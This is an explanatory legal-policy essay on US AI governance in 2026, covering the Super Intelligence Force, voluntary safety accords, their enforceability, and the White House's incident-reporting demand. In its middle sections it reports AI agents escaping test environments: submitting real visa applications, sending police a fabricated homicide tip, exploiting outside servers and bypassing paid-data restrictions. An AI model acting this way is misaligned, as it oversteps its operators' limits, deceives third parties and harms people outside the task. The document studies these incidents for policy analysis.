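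The SI Force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that meeting, the period ends on February 12, 2027. A charter that officials adopt for themselves can divide up their work, but it cannot give them power over anyone else. It also differs from a charter under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which the SI Force doesn't need while all its members are federal officials.

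Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross will run a working group on the safety accord that AI executives signed in September, and Michael will build a system for developers to report incidents. The members also asked PCAST for a report on AI risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported and Stan relayed.

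Trump's September 29 order on the term "Super Intelligence" came five days before the SI Force and did not create it. For now, the order applies the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence to the new term, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose an updated definition to Congress. A later president could revoke the order without affecting the SI Force.

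In November, the Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (quoted in Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). The task force cannot prosecute people under existing criminal laws, though the department can.

### Whether the SI Force adds any power

A president can direct his officials to work together without asking Congress, and the SI Force needs no other authority to meet and plan. But bringing four officials together does not give them any power that their agencies lacked. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and doesn't regulate developers. Kupor's office manages rules for federal employees. Michael can influence the Defense Department's research and, through it, what the department wants from suppliers. Ferguson's commission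 can compel developers, but only under its own statute.

The law also limits the group's budget. Congress's annual spending laws routinely bar agencies from jointly funding a committee without specific statutory approval. Each agency can pay its own staff to take part, but without that approval the agencies could not pool their money to hire a large permanent team.

The SI Force's main advantage is its access to the president. If two agencies disagree about who should receive a developer's warning, its leaders can get a decision from Trump or Wiles. They can also make sure that one agency knows what another has learned. This may save developers from answering the same question repeatedly, but it is also risky. Ferguson opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and he is also one of the officials they are supposed to cooperate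 with. Membership of the SI Force does not by itself stop him from using what he hears there. Larkfield would want written limits on how its information could be used before it told the group about an escaped agent.

The SI Force's records may also be harder to obtain than those of its members' agencies. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the appeals court in Washington held that a White House task force of senior officials under President Ronald Reagan was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, because it had no substantial authority independent of the president. The SI Force closely resembles that task force. Someone seeking its records would do better to request the copies held by the FTC or the Defense Department.

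### Three test cases

If a president invites six chief executives to the White House for an afternoon and asks each of them about AI security, the group is not an advisory committee. In a 1993 case about Hillary Clinton's health care task force, the same appeals court explained that the Act covers groups that have, in large measure, an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. Executives who each speak for their own company lack these features. The September meeting at which executives signed the accord is a slightly harder case because they agreed to a common text, but they were making promises to the government rather than advising it. If Trump had asked the same six to return every month with joint recommendations, they would probably have counted as an advisory committee.

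If the government sets up a standing panel of executives to recommend rules for releasing new models, that panel is clearly an advisory committee. It needs a charter and open meetings, and its members can't all come from the companies that want to release models. PCAST is close to this kind of committee. Trump launched it in January 2025 to bring together people from academia, industry and government, and its members include Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Lisa Su, who runs the chip company AMD. It has no regulatory power, according to Particle News' *White House names first 13 to rebooted science council*. When PCAST gives the SI Force its risk report, officials will be getting advice partly from executives whose companies the advice concerns. The Act doesn't forbid this arrangement, but it lets outsiders see and challenge it.

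The result could be different if the industry formed the panel. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says that Clayton may let industry leaders establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. The ruling in *Public Citizen* suggests that the Act would not apply if developers chose the organisation's members and paid its costs, even if officials often asked for its views. The Act probably would apply if Clayton chose the members and set the agenda. He might then try to use the exemption for his own office, but he would have to determine that national security prevented compliance, and it's doubtful that the exemption would cover a committee that really belonged to the White House.

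In the third case, companies and agencies meet every week to exchange threat data. The Act does not cover the group while its members only share facts. Gold Eagle's participants are also supposed to coordinate their responses, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Agreeing on who will install which patch is still coordination rather than advice. But if a bank and a developer persuade the others to recommend that CISA require every hospital to install a patch within ten days, the group has given collective advice on government policy. CIPAC used to cover such discussions. Without it, the official in charge may have to stop the discussion or ask for each company's view separately.

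### What closed meetings cost and what they buy

When a committee is exempt from the openness rules, outsiders cannot see how it reached its advice. The public knew who sat on Homeland Security's AI board and could read the framework it helped develop, but could not attend the discussions and judge whether chief executives had talked the board out of a stricter duty for their own companies. Exemption also removes the legal requirement for balanced membership, so smaller developers and critics of the industry may have no seat.

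Companies can speak more freely in return. A utility will not describe an unfixed security flaw in its network at a meeting that a hacker can attend. A developer may also be reluctant to admit in public that its safeguards failed, even if the details would not help an attacker.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act already allows closed meetings on many of these subjects, so the need for secrecy alone is a weak reason for a complete exemption. The need for speed is a better reason, because fifteen days' notice of a meeting makes little sense when attackers are already inside a power company's systems, and nobody can prepare a balanced membership list overnight. CIPAC's exemption was therefore easier to justify for urgent planning than the AI board's was for general advice on safe use.

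There is little evidence of how much an exemption increases candour, because researchers cannot easily compare what people say in closed meetings with what they would have said in open ones. Whatever the effect, Homeland Security could make exempt committees more transparent, since Section 871 does not stop it from publishing their agendas, final recommendations and any dissents with sensitive details removed. A company could still report a flaw in private, and a competitor or a patient at an affected hospital could learn what the government had been advised to do about it.

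## Public commitments and signed accords

A public commitment is a promise that companies make to a government in a published document, with no stated legal penalty for breaking it. Officials can obtain one within weeks and without a vote in Congress, and a company can sign one without accepting oversight by a regulator.

Unlike a public commitment, a contract can be enforced in court. Under US law, the parties must agree on reasonably definite terms, and each must normally give or promise something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. If Larkfield, the imaginary developer, supplies a hospital with its model for a monthly fee, both sides provide consideration, and either can sue if the other breaks the agreement. In a public commitment, usually only the companies make promises. Their signatures show that they accepted the text, but not that they agreed to let a court enforce it.

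### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, four of which concerned security: testing models before release with help from outside experts, sharing information about risks with governments and each other, protecting unreleased weights, and making it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The administration promised an executive order and legislation, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

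Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments have not expired under their own terms, even though Trump revoked the executive order that built on them.

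The British and South Korean governments obtained a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Each promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Most of the largest developers published a framework in time, but several other signatories did not.

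### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies on what their public disclosures showed they had done. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only slightly above half.

The companies scored especially poorly on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. A company could also score well by publishing a policy that its engineers ignore.

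Public evidence is most useful for checking promises to publish something or to offer the public a service. Anyone can check whether a safety framework exists, when it appeared, and whether a company pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. But people can still disagree about what a promise meant. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025 and published a first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. No one disputed the dates, but Google had called the early version experimental, and the commitments did not make clear whether they covered experimental versions.

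Outsiders can rarely check promises about what happens inside a company. In September 2026, The New York Times reported, based on company e-mails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Scoring OpenAI's published policies would not have revealed this, and a company that acted the same way but had fewer leaks would have looked better.

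Wang and her colleagues recommended that companies disclose, in a form others can verify, how they meet each commitment. This is reasonable for most of the eight commitments, but a full description of how a developer protects its model weights would also help someone steal them. For weights, it would be more practical for an independent auditor to review the details in confidence and publish a short conclusion.

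### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, six companies made a commitment to President Trump that includes independent auditors. It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but many people call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump posted the text on Truth Social, and the American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also carries it.

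Trump signed it himself. Leaders of five developers also signed: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Sundar Pichai for Google. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips that developers use. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) quotes at length:

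1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also make sure its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal checking team.** It confirms that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
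3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent party makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks use a similar structure, in which the people who run a risky business, the people who check them and the auditors report separately to the board. It can work well because an engineer who wants to ship a product does not get to decide whether the safety checks were good enough. In banking, though, regulators can examine the whole system and punish a bank that neglects it.

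*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects the wording about hacking to recent disclosures by three signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had reached beyond their tests.

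The companies set no date for the first audit, no standard for auditors to apply and no rule on who counts as independent. An auditor who finds a serious weakness reports to the board committee, but the companies did not promise to publish the finding, send it to CAISI or delay a release. The four layers also do not include protecting model weights from theft, the 2023 promise for which Wang and her colleagues found the least evidence.

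Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it and that a committee of about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Oversight has since gone to the SI Force's working group, which has no power of its own to demand an audit report.

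The signatories disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start, and Amodei told reporters that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated its goal as achieved. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomed a path toward self-regulation but identified unanswered questions.

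Other critics doubted that companies should police themselves at all. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, warned that incidents like the recent hacks would have greater consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps, or had promised them before. This makes it hard to credit the accord with later improvements. In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. He considers the accord's steps similar to this work, but embedded evaluators go further than the accord requires, and Anthropic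 had committed to them separately.

The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps regardless, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). This wording does not commit any signatory to supporting a particular bill.

### Whether the accord requires incident reports

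On October 9, ten days after the signing, the SI Force declared that AI companies must notify the government of security incidents involving their models and fix the cause. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported the requirement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the SI Force called it a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalty for noncompliance.

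The SI Force invoked a "memorandum of understanding" with the companies. It probably meant the accord, which was days old and dealt with models that enter other people's systems, but the accord does not have that title and there are other candidates. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are memoranda of understanding, although they concern testing. The companies at the August meeting on early access also agreed to the government's unpublished framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). No public document confirms which one the SI Force meant.

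If the SI Force meant the accord, the text does not support its demand. The companies promised to resolve problems promptly, which is part of what the SI Force wanted, but they did not promise to tell the government about those problems. The only reports in the four layers go to a company's own directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They might discuss incidents at those meetings but are not required to.

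The SI Force would have had a better argument if it had cited the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to work toward sharing information, including with governments, about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Five of the accord's six signatories had made that promise, all except xAI. But the promise is also vague and carries no penalty, and Trump's officials would have had to rely on a promise made to Biden.

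### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

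| | Companies | Outside testing or audits | Information for governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7, later 16 | Testing before release, partly by outside experts | Information about risks |
| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Outside evaluations considered "as appropriate" | Some details of safety work that companies cannot publish |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | 6 | An independent auditor or evaluator for each company | None |
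| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 | Testing "where appropriate" | Shared alerts about serious incidents |

The Paris Call has stronger terms on incidents than the Joint Commitment but weaker terms on outside checks, because it lets a company decide that testing is not appropriate for a particular model. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, so they have promised to share alerts and hire auditors. But the US government is not a party to the Paris Call, so the SI Force could not sensibly treat it as a promise to Washington.

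Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles in December. King Charles III had invited people to discuss AI at Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The companies promised a "human-centred approach" to developing AI. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a promise, and it is not clear that the companies made it to any government.

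### What "morally binding" could mean in law

Trump told reporters that the Joint Commitment was "morally binding". American courts have long distinguished moral obligations from legal ones. In *Mills v. Wyman* (1825), a Massachusetts father promised to pay a stranger who had nursed his dying adult son, then refused. The state's highest court accepted that he had a moral duty to keep his word but would not make him pay, because the stranger had given him nothing in exchange for the promise. Courts have since made exceptions, mostly when someone promises to pay for a benefit they have already received themselves.

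Trump called the accord morally binding on the day he signed it, which would help a company that wanted to escape it. Parties can make a serious agreement and still choose to keep it out of court, and judges respect that choice if the parties make it clear. Trump's description is good evidence that nobody expected lawsuits.

A moral obligation can still influence behavior. Some American states issue "moral obligation bonds", where the legislature states its intention to cover any shortfall but has no legal duty to do so. Investors buy them because a state that failed to cover a shortfall would pay more to borrow afterwards. An AI developer that broke the accord might lose customers or staff, or find Congress more willing to regulate it. These pressures only work if people learn of the breach, and the companies did not promise to publish their audits.

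### Suing over the promise itself

Suppose Larkfield had also signed the accord. It hires an outside auditor, then learns that a rival will release a model in three weeks. To beat the rival, Larkfield cancels the audit and releases its own model.

A lawsuit for breach of contract would probably fail because, although Trump signed the accord, the government promised Larkfield nothing in it. The Justice Department could argue that Trump held back from regulating in return. But he said on the same day that he would never stifle AI, so he does not seem to have given up anything he wanted to do.

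Larkfield's rivals might have a slightly better argument, because six companies made the same promise in the same document and each promise could count as consideration for the others. But the evidence that nobody meant the accord to be enforceable would still weigh against them, and they would have to show how the missing audit harmed them. Customers and members of the public would have a weaker case, since courts seldom let outsiders enforce an agreement unless its parties clearly meant to give them that right.

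The vague wording is another obstacle. The text sets no deadline, so Larkfield could argue in court that it has only postponed the audit. It could also argue that a consultant's tests last year counted as an independent assessment.

Under the US doctrine of promissory estoppel, courts sometimes enforce a promise made without consideration if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. A hospital might argue that it skipped its own safety review because Larkfield had promised an audit, but few judges would think it reasonable to rely on a one-page pledge with no date. The hospital would have much better evidence if Larkfield had sent it a letter saying that the auditor would finish before delivery.

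### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, whether or not there is a contract. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

In an FTC case, Larkfield's website would matter more than its signature on the accord. If the site says "independent auditors check our safety controls" after Larkfield has cancelled the audit, the statement is false, and the FTC would have a strong case. If Larkfield said nothing beyond the accord, the FTC would have to argue that a company that doesn't withdraw a public promise implies that it is keeping it. Larkfield would answer that it intended to hold the audit when it signed, and that changing its plans later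 was not deceptive.

The FTC has enforced voluntary promises before. Companies could choose whether to join the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for moving personal data from Europe to the United States, but those that joined had to declare publicly that they followed its rules. The FTC brought cases against companies that made this claim falsely. The accord does not require a similar declaration, but its signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology. That makes it harder for a company to argue that its promises were meant only for the president.

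A successful case would usually end in an order that forbids Larkfield from misrepresenting its audits. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. The order might not require Larkfield to conduct the audit, because the company could comply by no longer claiming to have one.

The FTC would also have to choose to bring a case. Duball noted that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC. The FTC is nevertheless investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Consumers cannot sue under section 5, but state attorneys general can bring similar claims under state law, as can consumers in many states.

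### Misleading investors

A company that sells shares can face much larger penalties for misleading investors. The main federal rule, Rule 10b-5, forbids false or misleading statements about important facts when people buy or sell securities, including shares in private companies. Investors who sue must show that the company knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result.

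If Larkfield skips the audit and tells investors nothing about audits, it is probably safe. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule that bans misleading statements, but half-truths do. Larkfield would be telling a half-truth if its annual report described its four layers of safety controls without disclosing that one of them did not happen.

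Investors would still have to show that the audit mattered to the share price. A judge might dismiss "we take safety seriously" as a vague boast that nobody relies on. A specific claim that an auditor approved the controls before release is harder to dismiss, especially if the model later breaks into a customer's network and the shares fall.

Companies often protect themselves by listing risks. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to a Reuters report that Duball relays. Such warnings help a company only if they are honest. A statement that Larkfield "may be unable to complete" an audit could mislead investors if the company had already cancelled it. The law is stricter for public offerings of new shares, where buyers can usually recover from the company over a false statement in its registration documents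 without proving intent to mislead.

The board committee creates another legal risk. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's most serious risks. Shareholders who sue directors for failing to do so rarely win. But if Larkfield's committee received a written warning that the audit had been cancelled and did nothing, shareholders could use that warning as evidence against the directors.

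### Writing the audit into a purchase

An agency that buys Larkfield's model can solve most of these problems by putting the audit in the purchase contract. The agency pays, so there is consideration. The contract can also include terms the accord lacks, such as an independent audit within 90 days before each major release, a named audit standard and a copy of the report for the agency.

If Larkfield then skips the audit, the agency can respond without relying on an FTC case or a fall in the share price. It can demand the audit, withhold some payments, or end the contract and claim its own losses. It can also record the failure in the database that officials consult before awarding new contracts.

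Larkfield would be in more serious trouble if it sent an invoice falsely certifying that the audit had taken place. The False Claims Act makes a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who knows the claim is false can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The lie must be material to the decision to pay, as the Supreme Court emphasised in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If officials knew about the missing audit and kept paying anyway, Larkfield could use that as evidence that the lie was not material.

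The clause covers only what the agency bought. Officials could not use it to stop Larkfield from selling the model to a bank, and the duty would end with the contract unless the parties agreed otherwise. Federal purchasing rules generally favour standard commercial terms for commercial products, so an official who wants the audit may have to justify it. The bank can negotiate for the same clause in its own contract, and Larkfield may well agree if it needs the sale.

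## When a voluntary request carries pressure

No law makes a developer sign the accord or give the government early access to a model. But the officials who ask for its cooperation may also be able to investigate it, block its exports or cancel its contracts, so it may agree to things it would otherwise refuse. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned clients after Executive Order 14409 that voluntary frameworks with wide participation tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet. Companies that stay out may then face informal pressure.

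In autumn 2026 the White House pressured developers twice. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US agencies had tested them, and it told all developers that reporting incidents was "not optional".

### Four ways to get a company to agree

Suppose a White House official wants Larkfield to report every case in which one of its models gets into someone else's computer system. She could try any of these:

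- She can persuade Larkfield by explaining that a quick report would help hospitals protect themselves. If Larkfield refuses, it loses only her good opinion.
- She can bargain by offering something the government is free to give or keep, such as classified warnings about foreign hackers.
- She can threaten to use a lawful power. For example, she might say that if Larkfield stays silent, the FTC will look into its advertising.
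- She can threaten to use a power the government lacks, such as stopping Larkfield's next release when no law allows it.

A bluff can work as well as a real threat, because Larkfield might need months in court to prove that nobody had the legal power to stop its release, and by then a rival would have taken its customers. An official can also leave the threat unspoken. If the FTC is already investigating Larkfield, a polite phone call from the FTC's chairman may be enough.

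### What prompted the demand of October 9

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

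On July 18 another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

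Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. It told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8, and the next day it contacted the SI Force and published its report. The report also describes models that exploited flaws in outside servers and bypassed restrictions on paid data. Anthropic said it had turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

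Philadelphia police called the delay of about two months "unacceptable". Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so a duty to report immediately would have shortened only the last part of the delay. Better monitoring would have shortened it more.

### What the SI Force demanded

The four leaders of the SI Force, one of whom chairs the FTC, responded on October 9 with a statement that Curi and colleagues printed in full. They told Anthropic to inform the affected organisations and the public at once and to help anyone its models had harmed. They said all other developers must also "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the damage, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and add safeguards. The leaders added that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" and that delay "will not be tolerated".

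They named no statute or penalty, and they didn't define "incident" or say which agency should receive the reports. The "memorandum of understanding" they cited was probably the September accord, which does not require such reports. On the day of the accord, the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

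The demand therefore had no visible legal basis, and officials did not supply one when they followed up. The reporting system that Emil Michael of the Defense Department is building should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten practices. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called them the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. These agencies have the most expertise, but their practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government, which White House officials had called mandatory a week earlier.

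The practices also differ in scope from the demand. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote them for "control incidents", in which an AI agent oversteps its operator's limits without instruction. The visa applications seem to fit this definition, even though nobody was hacked. Michael's system is supposed to cover jailbreaks too, but these fall outside the definition because an attacker directs the model. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The SI Force did not say whether Larkfield would have to report near-misses.

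There is no sign that the government had published a rule, a reporting form or a legal basis for the demand by early December. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) said on November 30 that companies still decided how, when and what to report. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) suggested that Congress could create a reporting regime.

The demand's effect would be hard to measure because developers were already disclosing incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three that the company had reported on July 30. OpenAI disclosed six in September, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). A developer that reports another incident may be obeying the SI Force or doing what it would have done anyway.

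Complying also carries a legal risk. Hoefer points out that a candid report can give a plaintiff or a prosecutor evidence of what engineers knew. The SI Force cannot limit how others use a report, so only existing laws, such as the 2015 information-sharing act, would protect Larkfield.

### The request to test in the United States first

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and also gave a blunter reason: "Because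 they're American companies".

Anthropic appears to have complied. It kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute and said the model was available only to some US organisations, though it was working with the government to expand access. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. OpenAI declined to comment, and the reports do not establish whether it withheld anything.

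*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an October 11 Telegraph report that the administration dropped the request within weeks. Anthropic's access arrangement, at least, seems to have resumed. In December the institute published results from its tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

The National Cyber Director has no power to stop a company from sharing a model abroad, but the Commerce Department does, as Anthropic had learned from the June export controls. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. In July, people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating who could have the newest models, while a White House official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier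 AI models*, 2026, a copy of the CNBC report on ChinaTechNews.com). Anthropic therefore knew that refusing a request might harm its business, even if no one threatened it.

### When pressure breaks the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech from government interference. Officials can violate it without passing a law or punishing anyone, as two Supreme Court cases show.

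*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a commission that Rhode Island had set up to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission could not ban books or fine booksellers, but it sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that the state was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. Although the distributor was legally free to ignore the notices, the Court reasoned that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

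The second case, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), involved an official with real power, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that she had privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations there if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Vullo could pursue insurance violations, but she could not use that power to punish the NRA for its views.

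Under *Vullo*, a court asks whether an official's conduct, seen in context, could reasonably be understood as threatening government action in order to punish or suppress speech. It considers the official's words and tone, whether she had power over the target, whether the target perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. No single factor is decisive.

Pressure alone isn't enough for a First Amendment claim, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a concurring opinion. A developer would have to show that the activity was protected speech, that officials threatened the developer, and that they did so because of the speech.

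### The reporting demand under these rules

The second point is the easiest to prove for the reporting demand. Its wording, including "not optional" and "will not be tolerated," is stronger than a suggestion. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helped lead the group that issued the statement while his agency was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The leaders mentioned no specific penalty, but Rhode Island's commission made effective threats without the power to impose one, because prosecutors might act on its recommendations. The SI Force similarly includes officials who can act through their own agencies.

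Silence about an incident is harder to defend as protected speech. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, even about facts. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of the money had actually reached charities. But the Court added that the state could publish the financial forms it already required fundraisers to file. Governments routinely require factual reports from banks, airlines and drug companies, and courts rarely find that these requirements violate the First Amendment.

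Larkfield would therefore have a weak claim against a duty to report incidents to an agency in confidence. It would have a stronger claim against an order to tell the public, especially if officials dictated what it had to say. The SI Force demanded both from Anthropic. However, courts give the government more room to require companies to disclose plain facts about their products, and they might treat a model's break-in as such a fact.

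*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* also both concerned officials who wanted to silence someone, whereas the SI Force wanted companies to speak. A court could extend the rule, since the First Amendment also covers compelled speech and the demand was plainly meant to obtain speech. But Anthropic would make a poor plaintiff because it contacted the government before the SI Force issued its statement. A developer that had decided to stay silent and changed its mind after October 9 would have better evidence of coercion.

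The absence of a statute gives developers a simpler argument. If the SI Force tried to fine Larkfield for not reporting, Larkfield could cite *Youngstown* and argue that Congress hadn't authorised the fine, without having to prove that its silence was speech.

### The British testing request under these rules

The first question is whether giving testers a model counts as speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export limits on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, another appeals court agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* but let the government regulate what code does when someone runs it.

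The argument in *Junger* applies less well to a model's weights. People write source code and can read it, but weights are numbers produced by training and mean little to anyone who looks at them. British testers also usually want to run the model to see what it can do, which strengthens the government's case. Anthropic could reply that it also tells testers about the model's weaknesses and hears their findings, and that this exchange is ordinary speech about safety. That argument would protect the conversation more clearly than the access. The institute could not bring the claim itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

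The evidence of a threat is also weaker than in October. Officials reportedly made a request and gave a reason, and no report describes them mentioning consequences. Anthropic would have to rely on context, mainly the June export controls. In *Vullo*, similar context supported the association's claim, but the association also alleged that Vullo had offered to overlook specific violations.

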